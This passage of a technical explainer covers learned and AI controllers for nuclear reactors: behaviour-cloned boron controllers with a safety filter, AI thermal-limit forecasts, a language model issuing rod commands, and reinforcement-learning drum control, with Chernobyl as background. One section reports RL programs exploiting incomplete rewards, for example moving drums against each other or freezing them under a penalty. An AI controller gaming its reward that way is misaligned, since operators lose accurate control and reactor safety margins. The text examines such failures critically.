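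dX/dt = γP + λ₁I − (λ₂ + σP)X

Here X is the amount of xenon, I is the amount of iodine and P is the power. The constant γ is the small share of xenon that fission produces directly, λ₁ and λ₂ are the decay rates of iodine and xenon, and σ measures how fast neutrons destroy xenon.

When power falls, neutrons destroy xenon more slowly, but the iodine from earlier operation keeps producing it. Suppose at full power neutrons destroy xenon three times as fast as it decays. If the operators halve the power, xenon rises by about a quarter over the next five and a half hours, then settles about a fifth below its original level. Something else has to add reactivity while xenon rises and remove it while xenon falls.

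Boron dissolved in the coolant can do this evenly throughout the core, but slowly. If a plant adds 10 kilograms of pure water a second to a loop that holds 250 tonnes, the boron concentration falls by 13% in an hour. That might be a drop from 1,000 parts per million to 866 early in the fuel cycle, but only from 100 to 87 near the end, which has about a tenth of the effect. EDF therefore raises the minimum power of its reactors in the last third of the cycle.

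Control rods act within seconds but distort the power distribution. They enter from the top, so they reduce power there and leave the lower half of the core producing a larger share. Xenon then builds up in the top, where fewer neutrons destroy it, and shifts power further toward the bottom. Hours later the extra xenon has decayed, and power can swing back toward the top.

### Axial offset and what its limit protects

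Axial offset measures how unevenly a core splits its power between top and bottom:

AO = (P_top − P_bottom) / (P_top + P_bottom)

Suppose a 3,000-megawatt core should produce 1,470 megawatts in its upper half and 1,530 in its lower half. Its reference axial offset is −60/3,000, or −2%. If the rods shift 90 megawatts from the upper half to the lower, the halves produce 1,380 and 1,620 megawatts, and the axial offset becomes −8%. The offset is then 6 percentage points from the reference, which exceeds a limit of 5 points, although only 3% of the core's power has moved.

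The limit exists because fuel fails where it is hottest, and part of the core can be too hot even when the reactor's total power is safe. A skewed core has less margin before steam films form on the rods, and its hottest pellets store more heat, which would make a loss-of-coolant accident worse.

The pellets also push harder on the cladding. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011) says that uranium dioxide expands about twice as much as the cladding for the same rise in temperature, and the pellets run hotter. The manual's limit for older boiling-water fuel is 13.4 kilowatts per foot of rod. Damage is expected when the cladding has permanently stretched by 1%, which would happen at about 25 kilowatts per foot in new fuel and 20 after long use. Pressurized-water fuel differs in detail, but these figures show roughly how far an operating limit is from damage.

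### An optimizer and a network that imitates it

*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, October 2026) describes a neural network that decides when to add boron or water. Grossetête works at Framatome, and Beja-Battais works both there and at Université Paris-Saclay. In the simulator, the control rods respond automatically to coolant temperature, so the network must keep the axial offset near its reference by adjusting the boron concentration alone.

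The network learned from an optimizer that uses nonlinear model predictive control. The optimizer starts from the current state of the core and the planned turbine power for the next 30 minutes. It divides those 30 minutes into three ten-minute blocks, each with one rate of boron or water injection, and simulates the core minute by minute. It searches for the three rates that keep the axial offset closest to the reference without leaving the 5-point band. It then moves forward in time and repeats the search.

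The developers recorded about 80,000 of the optimizer's decisions from 260 simulated 48-hour runs and trained the network to reproduce them, a method called behaviour cloning. They then let the network control new runs, recorded what the optimizer would have done in the same situations, and added those examples to the training data. This step matters because a network's small errors can take the reactor into states the optimizer would never have reached.

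The proposed network has separate input sections, called encoders, for slow quantities such as xenon and boron, for fast ones such as power and rod position, and for planned demand. A standard network processes all its inputs together. One version of the proposed network was also trained to reduce the overlap between its internal features.

Imitating the optimizer with a network saves time. For a 48-hour run, the optimizer needed nearly six minutes on one workstation processor, while a run with the network took 20 seconds, almost all of it spent simulating the reactor. The optimizer is already about 500 times faster than real time, but it can take up to a minute on a single difficult decision, and the computers built into plant equipment are much less powerful than a workstation. How useful the network is therefore depends on the plant's hardware and on how suddenly demand changes.

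### Good averages and broken limits

Beja-Battais and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 new 48-hour runs. They measured the squared distance between the axial offset and its reference, summed over each run, and counted a run as a failure if the axial offset ever left the 5-point band.

| Network acting alone | Average cost (optimizer = 1) | Runs within the limit | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
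| One encoder, standard size | 1.12 | 94.1% | 59 |
| One encoder, double size | 1.15 | 92.2% | 78 |
| Separate encoders | 1.08 | 97.8% | 22 |
| Separate encoders, less overlap | 1.07 | 95.3% | 47 |

The networks' injection commands differed from the optimizer's by less than 1% on average, yet 22 to 78 runs broke the limit, depending on the network. The test covered 2,000 days of operation, so the best network had a failed run about every three months and the worst about every 26 days.

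Such failures can be hard to see in an average because they are brief. Suppose the axial offset is normally 1 point from its reference and drifts to 6 points for ten minutes. The squared distance is 36 times its usual value during those minutes, but its average over the 48-hour run rises by only 12%. If this happened in 22 of 1,000 runs, the average across all the runs would rise by less than 0.3%.

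The paper also argues that lower cost does not predict fewer violations. In the table, the network with the lowest cost broke the limit more than twice as often as the network with the second-lowest cost. This is weak evidence, because chance in training may explain the difference. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) extended the work in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* and trained each design 20 times. The two designs with separate encoders then performed almost equally, staying within the limit in 97.4% and 97.0% of runs, and both had lower costs and fewer violations than the standard networks. Designs with lower costs did tend to have fewer violations, but no design was good enough to run alone.

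The optimizer's 100% score in the second paper's main test was guaranteed, because the developers used only demand patterns that it could follow within the limit.

In the failure the first paper illustrates, demand suddenly reversed about 15 hours into the run, after power had been rising for some time, and the axial offset fell below −5% under the network's control. This probably happened because the rods moved in to cut power, which pushed the power towards the bottom of the core, and boron acted too slowly to compensate. The paper describes most violations as relatively small but doesn't give their size or duration, which are needed to estimate damage.

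### Unfamiliar demand and a fallback controller

In the second paper, the developers tested such reversals separately. They changed the program that generates demand so that it could reverse a planned power change at short notice, which they say happens in real operation. The networks had never trained on such patterns.

| Share of runs within the limit | Network alone | Network with fallback |
|---|---|---|
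| Familiar demand, 500 runs | 93.6–97.4% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Sudden reversals, 175 runs | 10.2–25.6% | 98.5–98.7% |

Used alone, the networks broke the limit in at least three quarters of the runs with reversals, and their cost rose to between 2.9 and 4.7 times the optimizer's. A late change of plan was enough to put the controllers outside their training distribution, even though the reactor's physics was the same as before.

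The fallback design, a kind of safety filter, works much better. At each step, a program simulates the network's proposed injections over the next 30 minutes. If the axial offset stays within the band, the plant carries out the proposal. Otherwise, the optimizer takes over. On familiar demand, the filter rejected about 1.6% of the proposals, and the combined system ran 6.8 times as fast as the optimizer alone. With reversals, the filter rejected 3.1%.

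Even so, two or three of the 175 reversal runs broke the limit, although the optimizer could have kept all of them within it. This is probably partly because the filter checks only the next 30 minutes, while xenon's effects develop over hours. Actions that each pass the check can together lead to a state in which no safe action is available. Preventing this requires recursive feasibility, meaning that every approved action leaves at least one safe action for the next step. Beja-Battais and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not guarantee this, because the model is too complex for the necessary calculation.

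The filter also depends on the accuracy of its simulation. If a faulty sensor gives the wrong boron concentration, the network may propose a bad injection and the filter may approve it. The optimizer would have relied on the same wrong value. The filter protects against the network's errors but is not an independent layer of protection against errors in the data or the reactor model.

The first paper also describes an alternative in which the optimizer still makes every decision and the network only supplies its first guess. With this design, three of the four networks stayed within the limit in all 1,000 runs, and the double-size network did so in 99.6%. The optimizer stops after 30 attempts to improve its answer, so a bad first guess may explain the four failures. The design reduced computing time by only about 15%, but a plant that has enough computing power to run it has little reason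 to accept the riskier design.

Even the optimizer couldn't follow some demand without exceeding the limit. In those cases, the fallback design did no worse than the optimizer, but networks acting alone exceeded the limit by more. When the demand also reversed suddenly, the networks' violations were 10 to 24 times as large as the optimizer's. An operator would have to refuse such a request from the grid, whatever controller the plant used.

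### From a violation to physical damage

At a real plant, a violation would first set off an alarm. Operators would then correct the axial offset with boron or rods, or reduce power. Under a common version of the US rules, they have 30 minutes to bring power below 50% if the axial offset is out of bounds. Many pressurized-water reactors also have a trip based on the temperature rise across the core, and its setting automatically becomes stricter as the power distribution becomes more skewed. A learned controller that adjusts only boron cannot change that setting.

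A violation normally leads to damage only if an initiating event occurs while the reactor is outside the limit. Suppose a controller breaks the limit once every 91 days, for an hour each time. The reactor is then outside the limit about 0.05% of the time, and an unrelated initiating event that occurs once a year would coincide with a violation about once in 2,200 years. The two could coincide more often than that because they may share a cause. A grid disturbance can trip the turbine and also reverse the demand, which can make the controller break the limit.

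Equipment damage is more likely than fuel damage, and it would come from how the plant responds to violations. EDF reports that power changes put little stress on the valves that let steam into the turbine, and that stopping and restarting is more likely to start cracks in them. Shutdowns also send cool water through pipes that normally carry feedwater at more than 200 °C. If these pipes carry cool water for more than 900 hours in a fuel cycle, staff at French plants must inspect them at the next refuelling, and at 1,250 hours they must shut down the reactor for the inspection. Inspectors have found no defects so far.

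This is thermal cycling, in which metal expands and contracts until it cracks. Designers allow for a fixed number of these cycles, and plants count them. EDF calculates that some of its reactors would reach their allowance early if load-following exceeded 80 terawatt-hours a year, about two and a half times the 2025 level. A controller that caused unnecessary trips would use up the same allowance, but no record would list the controller as the cause of a crack.

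Pellet-cladding interaction could damage the fuel. When part of a fuel rod runs at low power for days or weeks, its pellets cool and shrink, and the coolant's pressure slowly squeezes the cladding onto them. If the power there then rises quickly, the pellets expand faster than the cladding can adjust. Iodine from the fuel corrodes the stretched metal, and a crack can form before the cladding reaches 1% strain. Plants prevent this by limiting how fast power may rise after a long period at low power.

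In the earlier example, the lower half of the core produced 6% more power than it should have. A violation that small would raise a rod at the NRC manual's limit of 13.4 kilowatts per foot to 14.2, still far below the strain threshold of 20. Cracking by iodine is the greater concern. The 5-point band does not directly prevent it, because it has no rule about how long the fuel has been at low power or how fast the power in one region may rise. A plant would have to add such rules to both the optimizer and the filter.

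### Load-following without AI

Cladding has cracked in this way without AI. In the early 1970s, operators of boiling-water reactors and of Canada's Pickering plant found damaged fuel after ordinary increases in power. The manufacturer General Electric responded with rules for raising power slowly. The failures did not lead to core damage. A learned controller that raised local power too fast would probably cause the same kind of fuel damage.

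French experience suggests that careful load-following is safe. Reactors there have done it since the 1980s, and EDF counted more power variations in 2024 than in any earlier year. EDF's study of the stress corrosion that affected part of the fleet in 2022 found no link to load-following, though the company expects more wear in feedwater heaters and turbines. France's nuclear regulator said in January 2026 that load-following did not affect safety, according to Le Figaro (2026).

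Human operators make similar mistakes. An operator who keeps adding water after the grid has cancelled a power increase makes the same physical error as the network in the reversal test. But Beja-Battais and colleagues compared their networks only with the optimizer, so the results don't show whether the networks would break the limit more or less often than a trained crew. Finding out would require testing operators on the same reversals in a simulator.

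Crews at different plants would respond somewhat differently to the same sudden change in demand, but copies of the same network in similar conditions could all make the same mistake at once. The grid might then lose several reactors when it needed them. EDF already worries about a similar problem with conventional control. Of its 74 shutdowns to balance supply and demand in 2024, three ended about a day late and four about six hours late, and the grid coped because the delays did not coincide.

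### AI predictions of thermal limits at Constellation

The Framatome controller is experimental, but US plants already use thermal-limit forecasts from Blue Wave AI Labs. Blue Wave began testing its tools at Constellation's Peach Bottom and Limerick plants in 2022 and has since deployed them there, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the two companies' agreement covers fuel planning for all of Constellation's boiling-water reactors. The primary documents describe software that checks neutron detectors and forecasts the margin to operating limits, while engineers and operators still decide what to do. Fierce Network's opinion article *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* makes the broader claim that Constellation uses AI to monitor temperatures inside the core.

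Engineers plan a fuel load before the reactor starts, using a simulation without live measurements. Once the reactor is running, a monitoring program corrects the simulation with readings from detectors in the core, and the corrected values often differ from the original ones. Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor (2026), in *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence*, trained a neural network on data from 11 fuel cycles at one reactor to predict the corrected values in advance. They used the ratio of the highest local power in the core to its limit, so 1.00 means the fuel is at the limit.

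In each of five tests, the network was trained on all the cycles but one and tested on the one left out. On average it cut the error by 72%, from about 4 percentage points to 1.1. As with Framatome's controller, the worst-case results were weaker than the average. The largest error in each cycle fell by only about half, from between 7.4 and 9.2 points to between 3.4 and 4.5. Some of the tests were also easier than real forecasting, because the training data included cycles later than the one being predicted.

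In September 2025, Blue Wave advertised an average error below 0.75% for its commercial product, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025). The published model was not that accurate in any of the five tests in the 2026 paper, though the commercial product is a variant of that model.

A better prediction lets engineers plan with less spare margin, which saves fuel. Suppose they used to plan for a peak of 0.91 to allow for an error of 9 points, and now plan for 0.955 because the AI has never been wrong by more than 4.5 points. If a new type of fuel made the AI as inaccurate as the old method, the peak could reach 1.045. Operators should see this on the detectors as it develops, and would move control rods or reduce power. The rod in the NRC's example would be at 14 kilowatts per foot, or 16.8 if power then rose to the 120% at which the reactor trips.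 Both figures are below 20 kilowatts per foot, so forecasting too low a peak would, on its own, mostly just reduce electricity output.

An error by the controller becomes more dangerous if the monitoring program is wrong in the same direction. According to the NRC manual, only procedures and licence requirements, not an automatic trip, enforce the thermal limit that keeps the cladding below 2,200 °F in a loss-of-coolant accident. If the staff believed a false reading, the reactor could run for weeks with more stored heat than its accident analysis assumes, and nobody would notice unless a pipe broke.

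Blue Wave's slides, *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2023), describe an event that shows how AI could contribute to this. A reactor's monitoring program showed the fuel at 0.975 of its limit and rising, while the AI predicted 0.92. Blue Wave identified seven suspect detectors, and bypassing them lowered the reading to 0.955. Staff then recalibrated the detectors with a probe that travels through the core, and the reading fell to 0.92. The AI's prediction was correct and saved the plant from an unnecessary cut in power. The Department of Energy's account of miscalibrated sensors at Limerick's second reactor in 2023 seems to describe the same event.

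If the AI had been wrong, the first steps could have looked much the same. Bypassing detectors whose readings differ from a model's prediction tends to bring the overall reading closer to that prediction, whether or not it is correct. Only the probe tested the prediction, because it took a new measurement. Running the probe before bypassing any detector would be safer if the reactor has enough margin to wait for the result.

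The slides also describe plans to use AI to align the probe's measurements, because the existing software sometimes shifts them by more than 6 inches (15 cm). AI could correct this error, but if similar models predict the margin, select the detectors to ignore and adjust the probe's data, the probe no longer provides an independent check. The plant could preserve that check by keeping the raw probe data and having an engineer align it by a separate method whenever the AI's results differ from the monitor's.

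## A language model that moves control rods, and the Chernobyl accident

Framatome's network adjusts boron, which changes a reactor slowly. Control rods act within seconds, so there is much less time to correct a wrong command. In December 2025, Lee, Roy and colleagues first posted *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, in which they trained a small language model to write rod commands for a simulated pressurized-water reactor. Commercial light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, lack most of what let power at Chernobyl run away in seconds and destroy the reactor, but a wrong rod command can still damage their fuel.

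### Reactivity and delayed neutrons

Each fission releases two or three neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of them that cause another fission, so power is steady when k is exactly 1. Reactivity measures the distance from that state:

ρ = (k − 1)/k

At a reactivity of 0.1%, each generation of neutrons is about 0.1% larger than the last. If every generation lasted 0.0001 seconds, power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second, and no operator or rod drive could keep up.

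Reactors are controllable because a small share of their neutrons is delayed. In uranium-235, this share, called the delayed-neutron fraction or β, is about 0.65%, and it comes from fission products that decay seconds or minutes after the fission. While reactivity stays below β, the chain reaction can't grow without the delayed neutrons, which slow its growth.

A sudden step in reactivity first causes a prompt jump in power:

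P₁/P₀ = β/(β − ρ)

With a delayed neutron fraction of 0.65%, a reactivity step of 0.1% multiplies power by 0.65/0.55, or 1.18, in a fraction of a second. Power then doubles roughly every 40 seconds if nothing else changes. A step of 0.3% would nearly double the power at once, and a step of 0.6% would multiply it by 13. At 0.65% the formula no longer applies because the reactor is prompt critical, meaning that the neutrons released directly by fission sustain the chain reaction alone. Power can then multiply many times within a second.

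The margin shrinks as fuel ages because plutonium builds up and lowers the delayed fraction to around 0.5%. The same 0.1% step then causes a jump of 25%. A controller trained only on a fresh core would therefore underestimate the effect of its commands in an older one.

As the fuel warms, its uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons, which counteracts a rise in power. This effect, called Doppler feedback, needs no sensor, software or moving part. It typically reduces reactivity by 0.003% per degree Celsius, so warming the fuel by 33 °C cancels a 0.1% step increase in reactivity.

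### How Chernobyl's reactor ran away

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs neutrons, so when it boils into steam, more neutrons are left to cause fission. The added fission raises the power, which boils more water. Engineers call this positive void feedback. Doppler feedback in the fuel outweighed it only at high power.

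On 25 April 1986, staff began reducing power to test whether a turbine that had lost its steam could run the pumps as it slowed, until the diesel generators took over. The grid controller had them hold at half power for about nine hours. When they resumed the reduction, power fell by accident to about 30 megawatts of heat, far below the 700 or more planned for the test. Xenon, the absorber that also complicates load-following, built up in the core.

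To overcome the xenon, operators pulled out most of the 211 control rods, but they could raise power only to 200 megawatts. The rods still in the core had the effect of about eight fully inserted ones, although the rules required at least 15.

The test began at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April. The pumps slowed, more water boiled, and the steam added reactivity. After 36 seconds, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods needed 18 to 20 seconds to enter fully, and at first they added reactivity at the bottom of the core. Below each rod's absorber hung a length of graphite with a column of water beneath it, and the descending graphite pushed that water out. Power exceeded ten times its rated level, the fuel broke apart, and explosions destroyed the reactor within about ten seconds of the button press.

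Staff had disconnected the emergency cooling system, which could have done little against a power surge this fast. They had also blocked the automatic shutdown that triggers when both turbines stop taking steam. That shutdown would have inserted the same flawed rods at the start of the test, so it is unclear whether it would have saved the reactor. International investigators mainly blamed the operators in 1986, but gave more weight to the design in a revised report in 1992.

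A controller judged only on how well it held power at 200 megawatts would have scored well until shortly before the explosion. The danger came from the rod positions, and the reactor had no automatic shutdown that responded to them.

### Rod accidents in light-water reactors

At Chernobyl, boiling raised the reactor's power and the shutdown rods raised it further. No sequence of rod commands can reproduce that combination in a commercial light-water reactor. The water in these reactors both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so losing water to steam weakens the chain reaction, though decay heat remains. The rods have no graphite ends, and in a pressurized-water reactor they drop into the core in two or three seconds. US rules also require the core's fast natural feedbacks, taken together, to oppose a rapid rise in power.

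The feedback also works in reverse, so cold water or collapsing steam bubbles can raise power. In a pressurized-water reactor with a lot of dissolved boron, warming the water can add a little reactivity, because boron leaves the core as the water expands. Plants limit this effect, and Doppler feedback still reduces reactivity as the fuel heats up.

Prompt criticality is possible in water-cooled reactors. In 1961 a worker at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, lifted the central control rod about 20 inches (50 cm) by hand. The reactor went prompt critical, and the resulting explosion killed all three people there. Designers of commercial reactors spread the absorbing power over dozens of rods and use drives that move them slowly.

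In a rod-withdrawal accident, those drives keep pulling when they should stop. A common type of drive has 228 steps and moves at most 72 steps a minute, so a complete withdrawal takes just over three minutes. If withdrawing a bank, a group of rods that moves together, adds 1% of reactivity, the average rate is 0.005% a second. Even without any feedback or trip, the reactor would take about two minutes to reach prompt criticality from a steady state. In practice, the fuel warms as power rises, which reduces reactivity. If each extra percent of power offsets 0.015% of reactivity, power takes about 50 seconds to climb from 100% to 118%, the level at which many accident analyses assume a trip. Analysts expect no fuel failures from such a withdrawal.

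Rod ejection, which follows a break in a rod's housing, takes only about a tenth of a second. If the rod is worth more than the delayed fraction, the reactor goes prompt critical and Doppler feedback has to end the burst. A standard approximation for the average rise in fuel temperature is:

ΔT ≈ 2(ρ − β)/|α|

Here α is the strength of the Doppler feedback. For a rod worth 0.85%, the temperature rise is 2 × 0.2/0.003, or about 133 °C, which takes roughly 10 calories per gram of fuel. Near the ejected rod, where power might be ten times the average, the fuel would gain about 100 calories per gram. Even counting the heat it already held, the fuel would stay below the US limit of 230. But cladding can fail at lower energies, especially after long use, so some nearby fuel rods might leak.

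Software that moves control rods determines how deeply they are inserted if a rod housing breaks and a rod is ejected, though it can't break the housing itself. An ejected rod adds little reactivity if it was almost fully withdrawn but can add much more if it was deeply inserted, so plants have operating limits on rod insertion. A controller that exceeded these limits could keep power at its target and still make an ejection accident worse than the safety analysis assumes.

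### The language model's rod commands

Lee and colleagues used a model with 360 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. Training it on the largest dataset took six hours on one consumer graphics card.

The simulated reactor had two rod banks. Every run began at the same power, with bank 1 fully withdrawn at 180 steps and bank 2 partly inserted at 100 steps. The model received the starting power and a target power, then wrote a final position, a start time and a speed for each bank. The simulator carried out the command and reported the final power.

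Training had two stages. The model first learned what valid commands look like, without seeing any power levels, and then learned which commands go with which changes in power. A version that skipped the first stage succeeded in only 0.3% of runs, even with an allowed error of 5%. The researchers trained separate models on three amounts of data and tested each in 2,000 new runs.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target power | Within 5% | Runs off by more than 10% |
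|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

More data clearly helped. The comparison with conventional control is less informative, because the conventional methods tested had to issue one command and wait, as the model did, while an ordinary controller measures power continuously and corrects its errors. Under that restriction, a simple formula that converts the requested change into a rod movement succeeded within 5% in 40.7% of runs, and a version with six separate settings did so in 75.8%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that better conventional controllers exist and don't claim to beat them.

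The best model missed the target by more than 5% in 53 runs, and in 52 of those it moved both banks simultaneously. It moved both banks together in only 75 runs, so rejecting such commands would have removed almost all the larger errors in this test. The paper gives the worst error as below 2% at one point, but the 53 misses show that it was between 5% and 10%.

Small changes in power were also the hardest for the model. It came within 5% of the target in every run with a change of at least 10%, but in only 86% of runs with smaller changes. The 5% margin is lenient for very small changes, because the model can succeed by doing nothing. If the target is 96% power and the model leaves the rods alone at 100%, the error is 4.2% and the run counts as a success. So every failed run with a request this small ended further from the target than if the model had done nothing.

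Commands that moved only bank 2 made up 76% of the test runs but about 30% of the training examples. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned which strategy was most reliable, but there may be a simpler explanation. Bank 1 started fully withdrawn, so it could only lower power, and every increase needed bank 2. If the model always writes its most likely command, it will also use the most common solution to a given request more often than that solution appears in the data. The simulator scored the model only after training, so those scores could not have caused its preference for bank 2.

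The researchers then trained a version of the model on two starting positions, the original and its mirror image. From the mirrored start, it used bank 1 alone in 41% of runs, up from 18%. This suggests it had learned something about which bank has more effect from a given position. But large errors returned, reaching 10.5% from the original start and 21.2% from the mirrored one. About 36 of 2,000 runs from the mirrored start missed by more than 10%.

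### What the final power leaves out

A run's score depended only on power at the end, so a dangerous run could score as well as a safe one. Suppose that a reactor at 90% power needs 0.15% of reactivity to settle at 100%. If the rods add it over several minutes, power rises smoothly. If they could add it all at once, power would jump to 117%, then fall back as the fuel warmed. Both runs would get the same score, although the second would come within one percentage point of the 118% trip level.

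The two cases differ in rod speed, which the model chose itself. The paper's definition of an acceptable command requires only that the speed be above zero. The definition also omits plant-specific operating limits, such as those on rod insertion, although reducing power by a large amount with rods alone is likely to require deep insertion.

Lee and colleagues did not test sensor faults, degraded rod drives or abnormal plant conditions. The model issued one command and received no feedback on its effect, so it could not have responded if a rod had stuck halfway. Every training example began at the same power, so the data did not show how the starting power changes the command needed. If an instrument read 3% low, the model would issue the usual command and the reactor's power would probably end about 3% too high.

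They also did not test a series of commands. A small error in the first would change the starting point for the second, and the main model had been trained on only one starting point. The runs were also too short for xenon to matter much.

Two further experiments extended the method. In the first, the team retrained the model for a simpler simulator, where it came within 1% of the target in more than 94% of runs. The training examples only reduced reactivity, so the experiment did not test raising power. In the second, the time allowed for the change varied between 60 and 100 seconds, and the share of runs within 1% of the target fell to 22.4%. In one version of that experiment, 52% of the model's outputs were not valid commands. A plant would need a rule for handling invalid outputs, such as leaving the rods where they are.

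Lee and colleagues say their results do not establish that the model is safe to deploy. In the near term, they see it suggesting commands for people to check in a simulator first, which fits the evidence much better than direct control.

### How many runs would be enough

The best model had no error above 10% in 2,000 runs. To find what this says about its true failure rate p, suppose the runs are independent and ask how high p could be with at least a 5% chance of seeing no failure in n runs:

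(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 2,000 runs, p is about 0.15%, so the test rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate of large errors above about 1 in 670. The table shows what different numbers of successful runs would mean for a plant that issued ten commands a day.

| Runs without a large error | Failure rate not ruled out | Large errors at one reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 5 or 6 a year |
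| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1 every 2 years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 27 years |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every 270 years |

The last row shows the one-in-a-million level that Bye associates with nuclear process control. A single large error during the 3 million runs would raise the required number of runs to about 4.7 million.

The main difficulty is making the runs represent the conditions the controller would meet, including old fuel, faulty sensors and unusual rod positions. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since one processor could complete 3 million runs in 35 days at one second each. Engineers would learn very little about other starting positions from 3 million runs at a single one, as the mirrored test shows. They can find faults much faster by searching deliberately for difficult cases, but they can't calculate a failure rate from the results without knowing how often such cases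 occur in a plant.

A controller does not have to reach one in a million alone if an independent trip system backs it up, but its own reliability still matters, even when the trip system is very good. If the trip system fails once in 100,000 demands and every large error needs a trip, a plant with 5.5 large errors a year would have an unprotected power error about once in 18,000 years. Not all of these errors would damage the core, but their rate is more than half the usual US target for core damage from all causes. With one large error every 270 years, the plant would have an unprotected power error about once in 27 million years.

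### Rewards that leave something out

Most other experiments with learned control of reactivity use reinforcement learning. A program acts in a simulator, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to raise the total. This training doesn't teach the program to avoid dangers that the reward leaves out.

Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in a simulated 22-megawatt microreactor. The design has eight drums around its core, each with an absorber on one side, and turning the absorbers away from the core raises power. The reward each second was:

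r = 2 − |p − p*|

Here p is the actual power and p* is the target power, both as percentages of full power. When one program turned all eight drums together, its average error in a 200-second test was 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for a conventional controller.

The researchers then let a program move each drum separately. Its error fell to 0.13 points, the best result in the test. But it turned the drums through 228 degrees in total, compared with 92 for the program that moved them together, because some drums worked against others. In a test of about five and a half hours, drums reached the limits of their rotation and the average error rose to 2.22 points.

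The simulator treated the core as a single point, so opposing control rod movements cancelled out. In a real core, they could leave one side much hotter than the other while total power looked right. The reward could not penalize uneven power because the simulator did not calculate it.

Tunkle and colleagues tried penalizing the program for moving the drums at different speeds, but it still moved them unevenly. With a heavier penalty, it tended to learn to keep all the drums still, which avoided uneven movement but was useless. Using the same program for every drum solved the problem, because drums at the same angle then always moved together. The average error rose to 0.39 points, about the same as the conventional controller's, and total movement fell to 95 degrees. Over the longer test, the conventional controller was about 30 times as accurate as this version.

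If a simulator calculates power in different parts of the core, a program trained on it can be rewarded for keeping that power even. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a program trained this way. The unevenness of the core's power measured 1.002, within the limit of 1.02. The program chose suitable drum positions for a given state of the core, which is easier than following demand in real time.

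Even when the reward includes a penalty for breaking a limit, the penalty may be too small to prevent violations. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, trained programs to adjust the power of a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt while keeping temperatures at a heat exchanger within limits, to reduce thermal cycling. With a weak fixed penalty, the program broke the limits 37% of the time. When training raised the penalty automatically for as long as violations continued, the figure fell to 0.15%.

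That result came from a simplified model of the plant, and a well-chosen penalty is little help if the model misrepresents what an action does. When Sun and colleagues moved a program trained on the simplified model to the full simulation, its commands oscillated as a temperature approached its limit, and the oscillations spread to other parts of the plant. They suspect that the simplified model had learned only from smooth changes and did not capture how sharply power responds to abrupt ones.

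Other designs limit the learned program's role or remove it. *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID* keeps the ordinary controller and adds a learned signal for fast changes in demand. A plant could cap that signal so that engineers would know its maximum size. *GURU* (2026) describes a simulated 100-kilowatt microreactor in which a physics model, rather than a learned one, determines the drum movements and can apply a cap on fuel temperature. This approach depends on an accurate physics model, but engineers can at least check the model's equations.

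Microreactors attract this research because their owners hope to run them in remote places with few staff. Bye thinks full autonomy might be acceptable for a reactor in a satellite or deep underground in a remote area, where the worst accident would harm few people, but expects that ordinary industrial plants will still need human oversight.

### What would stop a bad command

If a language model controlled the rods of a commercial pressurized-water reactor and ordered every bank withdrawn at full speed, several protections would act, most of them independent of the model.

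| Protection | Effect | How it could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum rod speed | Adds reactivity slowly | Software, not the drive hardware, sets the limit |
| Doppler feedback | Reduces reactivity as fuel heats | It can't be switched off |
| Trips on high power and on temperature rise across the core | Drop the rods | Faulty shared sensors, or someone blocks the trip |
| Limits on rod insertion | Reduce the worth of an ejected rod | The controller ignores them |

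The likely result is a reactor trip, with no fuel damage. Frequent trips would still wear out equipment, and each would place another demand on the safety systems. The controller must not be able to block a trip or change a trip setting, even temporarily for a test, as the staff at Chernobyl did.

Similar protections limit the microreactor that Tunkle and colleagues simulated. They capped each control drum's rotation at half a degree a second. Even if the drum worth they list, 0.511%, applies to each of the eight drums, turning them all outward would add at most about 0.018% reactivity a second. Without feedback, reaching the delayed neutron fraction of 0.48% would take at least 27 seconds, and warming the fuel and graphite by 73 °C would cancel that much reactivity. The design also has separate shutdown rods. The researchers did not simulate a prompt-critical accident, so these figures show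 only that the drums move slowly compared with the protections.

Fuel damage is more plausible if a controller moves one control rod alone. Total power may barely change while the fuel around that rod overheats, so the high-power trip may not act in time. In some US analyses of this accident, up to 5% of the fuel rods may lose proper cooling. Analysts accept this because control rods normally move in banks, and withdrawing one alone takes several failures or a deliberate action. A controller that can move each rod on its own, like the one that moved the drums separately, could withdraw one with a single wrong command. A plant can avoid this by not letting the controller change the connections between rods in a bank.

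## Remote control and falsified signals at Purdue's digital reactor

A simulator can test a learned controller's rod commands, but not the network that would carry them to a real reactor. Engineers have tested part of that connection at PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. In 2026, computers in Idaho automatically adjusted its power using a system that included a learned model. Running a reactor over a network adds the risk that the link will delay or lose messages, or that an intruder will falsify them.

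### A 10-kilowatt reactor

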